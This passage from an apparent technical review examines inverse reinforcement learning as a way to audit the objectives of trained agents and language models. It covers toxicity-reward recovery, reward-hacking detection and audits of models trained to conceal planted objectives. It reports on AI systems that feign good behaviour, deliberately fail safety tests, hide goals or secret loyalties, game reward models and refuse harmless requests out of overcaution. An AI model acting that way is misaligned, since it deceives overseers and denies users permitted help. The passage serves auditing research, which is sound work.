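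Looking inside the model can still help separate a false belief from an unusual goal. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks mistaken on the true map may make sense on the model's map. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from its activations, yet editing those activations to steer it towards a particular action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits.

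### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can predict. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward, that the observer can measure that reward, and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the original environment. The observer doesn't know what else the agent believes about how the world works.

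In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here a tablet and an injection. Engineers want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the records, 40% of patients had that blood pressure anyway. The injection helped all of them and the tablet helped half. As a share of the whole population, the injection's advantage is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

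For the other 60%, the records don't show what either treatment would do at the new blood pressure. The AI may believe the injection would help all of these patients and the tablet none, or the reverse. Its estimate of the injection's advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

He could do so if the new situation had been common enough. If 90% of patients in the records had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the advantage would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and he could be sure the AI would choose the injection. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, he can't rule out any choice, however much of its past behaviour he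 has seen.

The range widens again if the AI has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one, as the CoinRun agents did. Suppose the observer knows only that whenever a patient is healthy by the intended measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the patient is also healthy by the AI's measure. The injection's advantage can then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If he knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the advantage can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records don't help him predict it.

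These limits add to the identifiability problem in IRL. Most IRL results assume that the observer knows the agent's beliefs and has to infer its reward, whereas Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer can measure the agent's reward but doesn't know some of its beliefs. Someone auditing a trained system may know neither. However, the bounds allow the AI to believe anything that fits the records, including things no doctor would believe, so an observer who can rule out absurd beliefs will get narrower bounds.

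### Good behaviour as a means to something else

An agent may also behave well because doing so serves another goal. Arghal and colleagues mention that monitoring behaviour may not be enough because a system with the wrong goals could act as its developers wish, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that is useful to it.

Two rewards then explain the same behaviour, as with the penalties for lying and for getting caught lying. One is for good conduct itself, and the other is for something good conduct helps the agent get. In CoinRun, the experimenters could find out which reward the agent was pursuing by moving the coin, because the agent had no reason to hide it. An agent that behaves well as a means to something else might do so in every test it recognises as a test, so the analyst can't assume that a new environment will show the difference.

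Measures of goal-directedness have the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can influence its final goal only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the goal. An agent that can get what it wants only through approval will therefore seem at least as strongly directed towards approval as towards what it wants.

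## Can it show what objective a language model was trained on?

Chatbots are an unusually good test of IRL because their developers train them with an explicit reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. A researcher who has the reward model can treat it as the ground-truth reward and check whether IRL recovers it from the answers alone.

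Several groups have tried to infer a language model's training objective using the same basic design. They give the same prompts to the model before and after RLHF, then look for a reward function that scores the later answers higher. At best, this can show what the training rewarded. It is harder to find out what the model would pursue in an unfamiliar situation.

### From a change in probability to a reward

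For a prompt x, the original model gives each possible answer y with probability π₀(y | x). RLHF usually looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. KL is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new model's answers, and β sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score highly.

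For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier c. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β − c = 0, and therefore

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how this result can be turned round, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

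r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose β is 0.1, and RLHF raises one answer's probability from 2% to 8% while another's stays at 5%. The first answer's log-ratio is log 4 = 1.386 and the second's is 0, so the first answer's reward is 0.139 higher. An auditor who doesn't know β can still work out that a rise from 2% to 8% reflects twice as much extra reward as a rise from 2% to 4%.

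This is the softmax rule with temperature β, except that the answers start with different probabilities. The worms on the temperature gradient followed the same formula, except that the path they would have taken anyway replaces the original model.

The last term, β log Z(x), is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that behaviour determines the reward except for one unknown constant per prompt. If the reward model gave five extra points to every answer to a medical question, the trained model would behave the same way. The auditor can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same question, but not of answers to different questions.

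In practice, other limits matter more. The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training stops short of it. If the original model gives a certain answer once in a billion attempts, that answer will almost certainly never come up in training, so even a large reward for it has no effect on the trained model. The comparison also misses whatever the model had learned before RLHF. If the model flattered users 60% of the time both before and after RLHF, the log-ratio for flattery is zero.

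The log-ratio is also not evidence that the model was trained on a reward, because it can be computed for any two models. Someone could train a model only to copy Shakespeare, compare it with the model before training, and "recover" a reward for archaic words. Like the logarithm of the choice probabilities, this reward only restates what the model does.

Log-ratios may also be poor at judging new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF, trains the language model so that its own log-ratio serves as the reward, without a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared these log-ratios with separately trained reward models, using networks of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and found that the log-ratios consistently did worse.

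### Telling two models apart

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can calculate log-ratios directly, but a list of log-ratios is hard to interpret. An outsider may see only the text. She can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears, because a long answer hardly ever appears twice.

Beigi and colleagues get round this with a guessing game. A neural network scores five answers to the same prompt, one from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it, and has to pick out the new one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a given answer is the new one is its ratio π/π₀ divided by the sum of all five ratios. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

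P(answer i is the new one) = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

If the ratio is 4 for one answer and 1 for each of the other four, the chance is 4/8, or 50%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. A network that gets these chances right has learned the reward divided by β, up to the constant for each prompt. Other groups use pairs of one new and one old answer. The formula then becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons.

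In other words, the network learns to tell the new model's text from the old model's. Whether this still counts as inverse reinforcement learning is debatable. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends there, so there are no transition probabilities, no discount factor and no planning. The problem is closer to the one-off choices McFadden studied than to the problems in Ng and Russell. But the method keeps the essential step of IRL, which is to assume how behaviour depends on reward and then infer the reward from the behaviour.

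This simplification removes most of the usual ambiguity, because potential shaping needs a next state and so can't arise here. The ambiguity returns if the researcher treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and the same total reward can be divided among the tokens in many ways.

Researchers often call these pairs preferences, which is misleading because nobody has compared the two answers. The researchers assume that the later answer is better. If RLHF also made the answers longer through some quirk of the training process, the inferred reward would favour length, and the auditor would wrongly think the reward model had rewarded it.

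### Recovering a toxicity score

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied margin IRL to two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. RLHF used a toxicity classifier as the reward model, so it rewarded less toxic text. The researchers took the numbers the original model computes internally for each text and looked for a weighted sum that would score non-toxic text above toxic text. As in Ng and Russell's second algorithm, a shortfall counted for more than a surplus.

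Joselowitz and colleagues tested the inferred rewards on 500 online comments, half of them toxic. The reward from the smaller model classified 84% correctly and the one from the larger model 89%. When RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that IRL could be used to check the quality of RLHF.

These accuracies are weaker evidence about the training reward than they seem. At each step, the researchers fitted the reward to 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, so they had already sorted the text by the property they wanted the method to discover. An auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't sort the text this way. The inferred rewards also slightly outperformed the classifier that had served as the ground-truth reward. This would be useful in a toxicity filter, but it means the inferred rewards weren't faithful copies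 of the training reward, which would have repeated the classifier's mistakes.

The results for the larger model add to the doubt. RLHF reduced its share of toxic continuations only from 23.7% to 22.2%, which left little change in behaviour for IRL to explain, yet this was the model with the higher accuracy. For the smaller model, RLHF cut toxicity from 12.4% to 6.7%, and retraining the original model on the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%.

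Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but some gave high positive scores to non-toxic sentences while others gave strongly negative scores to toxic ones. Adding a constant to every score can turn the first pattern into the second without changing anything the model does. All eight rewards also came from a single run of the algorithm on the same data, so we can't use their differences to learn how people differ. The researchers nevertheless see the variety as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference.

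### What a narrowing posterior shows

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a posterior distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. They used seven language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, again with a toxicity classifier as the ground-truth reward. The data were pairs of 20-token continuations of the same prompt, one from before RLHF and one from after. The reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, and the prior for each weight was a bell curve centred on zero.

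The average inferred reward ranked the later continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and in 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Even the true reward would not rank every pair correctly, because the trained model sometimes gives the more toxic continuation. The AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one, was 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. In a second experiment, with a reward for helpfulness, the inferred rewards ranked about 73% of pairs correctly for both models.

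Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. To track the remaining uncertainty, they summed the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, this sum was −196 with one round and −897 with five. They conclude that the procedure dramatically reduces the ambiguity of the reward.

The drop of 701 is smaller than it looks because it is spread across 2,048 weights, one for each number this model uses to represent a text. A typical weight's standard deviation shrank by about 16%. Accuracy on pairs didn't improve (76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five), although the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

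More fundamentally, a posterior narrows as data arrive whether or not its assumptions are right, as it would for an observer in the two-button world who assumed the wrong discount factor. Exact Bayesian inference also gives the same posterior whether the same data arrive all at once or in five rounds. The extra narrowing must therefore come from the approximation if the single-round version had all the data, or reflect the additional data if it had only a fifth of them.

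The approximation can hide the ambiguity that an audit should reveal, because it gives each weight its own bell curve and ignores how the weights trade off. Take the agent that may like state B or the right button, where behaviour shows only that 0.9g + b = 1.99. Suppose g and b each have a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 presses, the correct standard deviation for g has fallen only to 0.74, because a higher g can make up for a lower b. The approximation gives 0.03, so an observer would wrongly think he had measured the agent's liking for B precisely.

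Retraining provides better evidence than the narrowing alone because it tests whether the inferred reward is good enough to train on. When Bou and colleagues trained the original Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

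### A correlation of 0.989

An auditor also needs to know when an inferred reward doesn't apply. Bou and colleagues report that the variance of the reward for a text correlated with the text's distance from the training data, with a coefficient of 0.989. They take this to confirm that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs.

Much of this correlation follows from the formulas. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of a text, rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. If the weights have independent variances σ₁², σ₂² and so on, then

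variance of the reward = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

The distance they used, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a text is from the average one, allowing for the spread of the features and the correlations between them. If the features are uncorrelated, its square is

φ₁² + φ₂² + …

When the weights all have similar variances, a text's reward variance is nearly proportional to its squared distance. For example, with weight variances of 0.6 and 0.7, a text with features (1, 1) has a reward variance of 1.3 and a squared distance of 2, while a text with features (3, 2) has 8.2 and 13. The average weights don't appear in either formula, so reversing the sign of every average weight would leave the correlation unchanged, and a reward that favoured toxic text would pass this test just as well.

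The same problem affects another of their tests, in which they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. The variance of the inferred reward identified the altered texts with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. Detecting such texts is useful, but a simple measure of how unusual a text is might do as well without an inferred reward, and would be a fairer baseline than the toxicity classifier.

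### Giving hard cases more weight

In most pairs, the later answer is obviously less toxic, so the pair does little to narrow down the reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) therefore put more weight on "failures", pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They train a second component of the reward only on these pairs, under stricter requirements. The algorithm can find failures from the scores alone or with toxicity labels as well. They tested it on 20,000 pairs for each of several small language models.

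The paper proves that the stricter requirements rule out some rewards that standard IRL would allow, and concludes that ambiguity falls. But the proof doesn't show that the true reward is among those that remain.

Counting pairs twice when the later answer is worse may distort the inferred rewards. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and RLHF raises the probability of the good one from 50% to 80%. If a researcher draws one answer from the model before RLHF and one from the model after, the later answer will be better in 40% of pairs, worse in 10%, and the same in the rest. The ratio of 4 to 1 gives the correct reward gap, log 4 in units of β. The reversed pairs aren't errors, since we need their frequency to estimate the gap. A method that counted them twice would find a ratio of 2 to 1 and half the gap. If RLHF had raised the probability to 90%, the same double counting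 would shrink the gap by only about a third, so it distorts the relative sizes of rewards as well as their scale.

This could explain a pattern in the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Patel and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward with a simplified version of STARC, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
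| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures found from scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version with the best AUC was further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from the scores gives the lowest distance, but this is inconsistent with their figures. Only the version with toxicity labels came closer to the true reward than standard IRL, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would have no such labels.

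The method does seem to produce a useful reward. A 360-million-parameter model retrained on it gave toxic continuations about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. One reward can evidently reduce toxicity more than another while being a less accurate account of what the original training rewarded.

### Separating the hacks from the rest

Beigi and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on a wider range of objectives. They used each of five known reward models in turn, then tried to infer the rewards from 50,000 sets of answers. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the maximum.) The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs.

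They also trained new models on the inferred rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of models trained on the true rewards. The new models won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. In a separate comparison of methods, the model trained on the inferred reward won 48.1% of the time, one trained only to imitate the answers won 38.5%, and one trained with DPO won 49.6%. Copying the behaviour therefore didn't require a separate reward, but having one lets an auditor analyse it directly.

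Their aim was to find reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a set of internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, so the reward splits in the same way:

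reward = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here f is how active a feature is in an answer and ω is its weight. The auditor then looks at answers she knows to be hacked. Suppose a feature normally adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 on average in the hacked answers. The method flags any feature that raises the reward and is more than two standard deviations above normal, so it flags this one, which is three above.

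The method flagged 22 features for a model that had learned to write long answers. Eight involved wordy elaboration, six repetition, five needless caveats, and three padding with lists. It flagged 19 for an overcautious model, mostly refusals and hedging. The combined score of the flagged features detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.88 for length, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule. For overcaution, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.63.

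The researchers then retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. Its refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, on harmful ones, so the improvement didn't come from refusing all kinds of requests less often.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of each kind of hacking to learn what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues write that it discovers these patterns without being told. This requirement is hard to avoid, because the inferred reward doesn't show what the developers intended. It can show that longer answers were rewarded, for example, but somebody has to say whether the developers wanted detail or brevity. The researchers acknowledge that needing known examples limits the method's use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

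### Putting a known reward into words

A developer who has the reward model may still not know what it rewards, because it is a large neural network. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use the model's scores to look for a plain-language description of what it rewards. Their system, Obj-Disco, solves a different problem from IRL because it takes the reward as input and outputs an explanation. It also uses copies of the language model saved at many points during training.

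The system builds its description one objective at a time:

1. Find the prompts where the current description predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Choose the proposed objective that most improves the prediction.
4. Keep it if other language models can score answers consistently from its wording and if those scores follow a smooth trend over training.

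Chen and colleagues trained new models on the resulting descriptions. These models earned more than 90% as much of the true reward as models trained on that reward directly. One reward model was supposed to promote helpfulness. Its description included more specific advice and longer answers, but also "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts." In 34 repetitions, the system reported an undesirable objective 58.8% of the time. Asking a language model to suggest objectives in one go never revealed one. Checking a list of 15 objectives that the researchers had written in advance revealed one 44.1% of the time, so a good list can work fairly well when people already know what to worry about.

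Obj-Disco's descriptions helped people only moderately. When participants saw sample answers that the system had chosen to illustrate an objective, they picked the right objective out of four 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In another study, participants chose which of four models behaved most like the original trained model. They picked the one trained on Obj-Disco's description 35.6% of the time, more often than any other, but they still picked the untrained model 20.6% of the time.

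An auditor without the reward model could combine the two approaches by reconstructing a reward model from the language model's answers, as Beigi and colleagues do, and then looking for a description of it. Any errors in the reconstruction would carry over into the description. The auditor would also need copies of the language model saved during training, which developers rarely publish.

### Objectives that someone has hidden

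In all the IRL studies above, the researchers knew the training objective and the model had not been trained to conceal it. A harder test is to train a model on an objective, train it to hide that objective, and give the model to auditors who don't know the objective.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the teams auditing the model failed even after tens of hours of work.

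Kocher and colleagues tried a closely related method on an open copy of this model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. At each of the first 30 tokens of a passage of ordinary web text, they recorded the 100 possible next tokens that had gained most from the extra training. They then counted which tokens came up most often across many passages. For a given piece of text, the change they measured equals the token's log-ratio plus a constant, so their method measures the same quantity as IRL without fitting a reward.

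The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several forms of "AI", and they pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. That is impressive, because the text had nothing to do with recipes or programming. But the tokens indicate only topics, which aren't enough to identify an objective. For example, the belief about Kotlin was that reward models penalise a particular way of writing code in it, which nobody could guess from the language's name. An auditor who read the log-ratio as a reward would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained to mention Kotlin and chocolate everywhere. The tokens are better used to suggest what to test next, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit.

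*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The most successful extra tool had another language model write many openings for the target model to continue, and raised the figure to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others.

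None of the 13 set-ups that Sheshadri and colleagues compared used IRL. The models in that study would be a demanding test for it. They learned their behaviours mainly by imitation, so there is no original reward to recover, although an inferred one might still describe what had changed. Choosing prompts would be a greater difficulty. The toxicity studies used prompts that were likely to bring out toxic text, but someone looking for an unknown loyalty can't choose prompts so well. If the loyalty shows in the answer to one prompt in a thousand, only about 20 of 20,000 random pairs will contain any sign of it, and a reward fitted to all of them will mostly reflect other differences.

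The planted behaviours also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. Only seven passed. The paper's own auditing method, which trains the model further, then worked on all seven. Anyone testing IRL on all 13 could easily mistake a badly planted behaviour for a failure of IRL.
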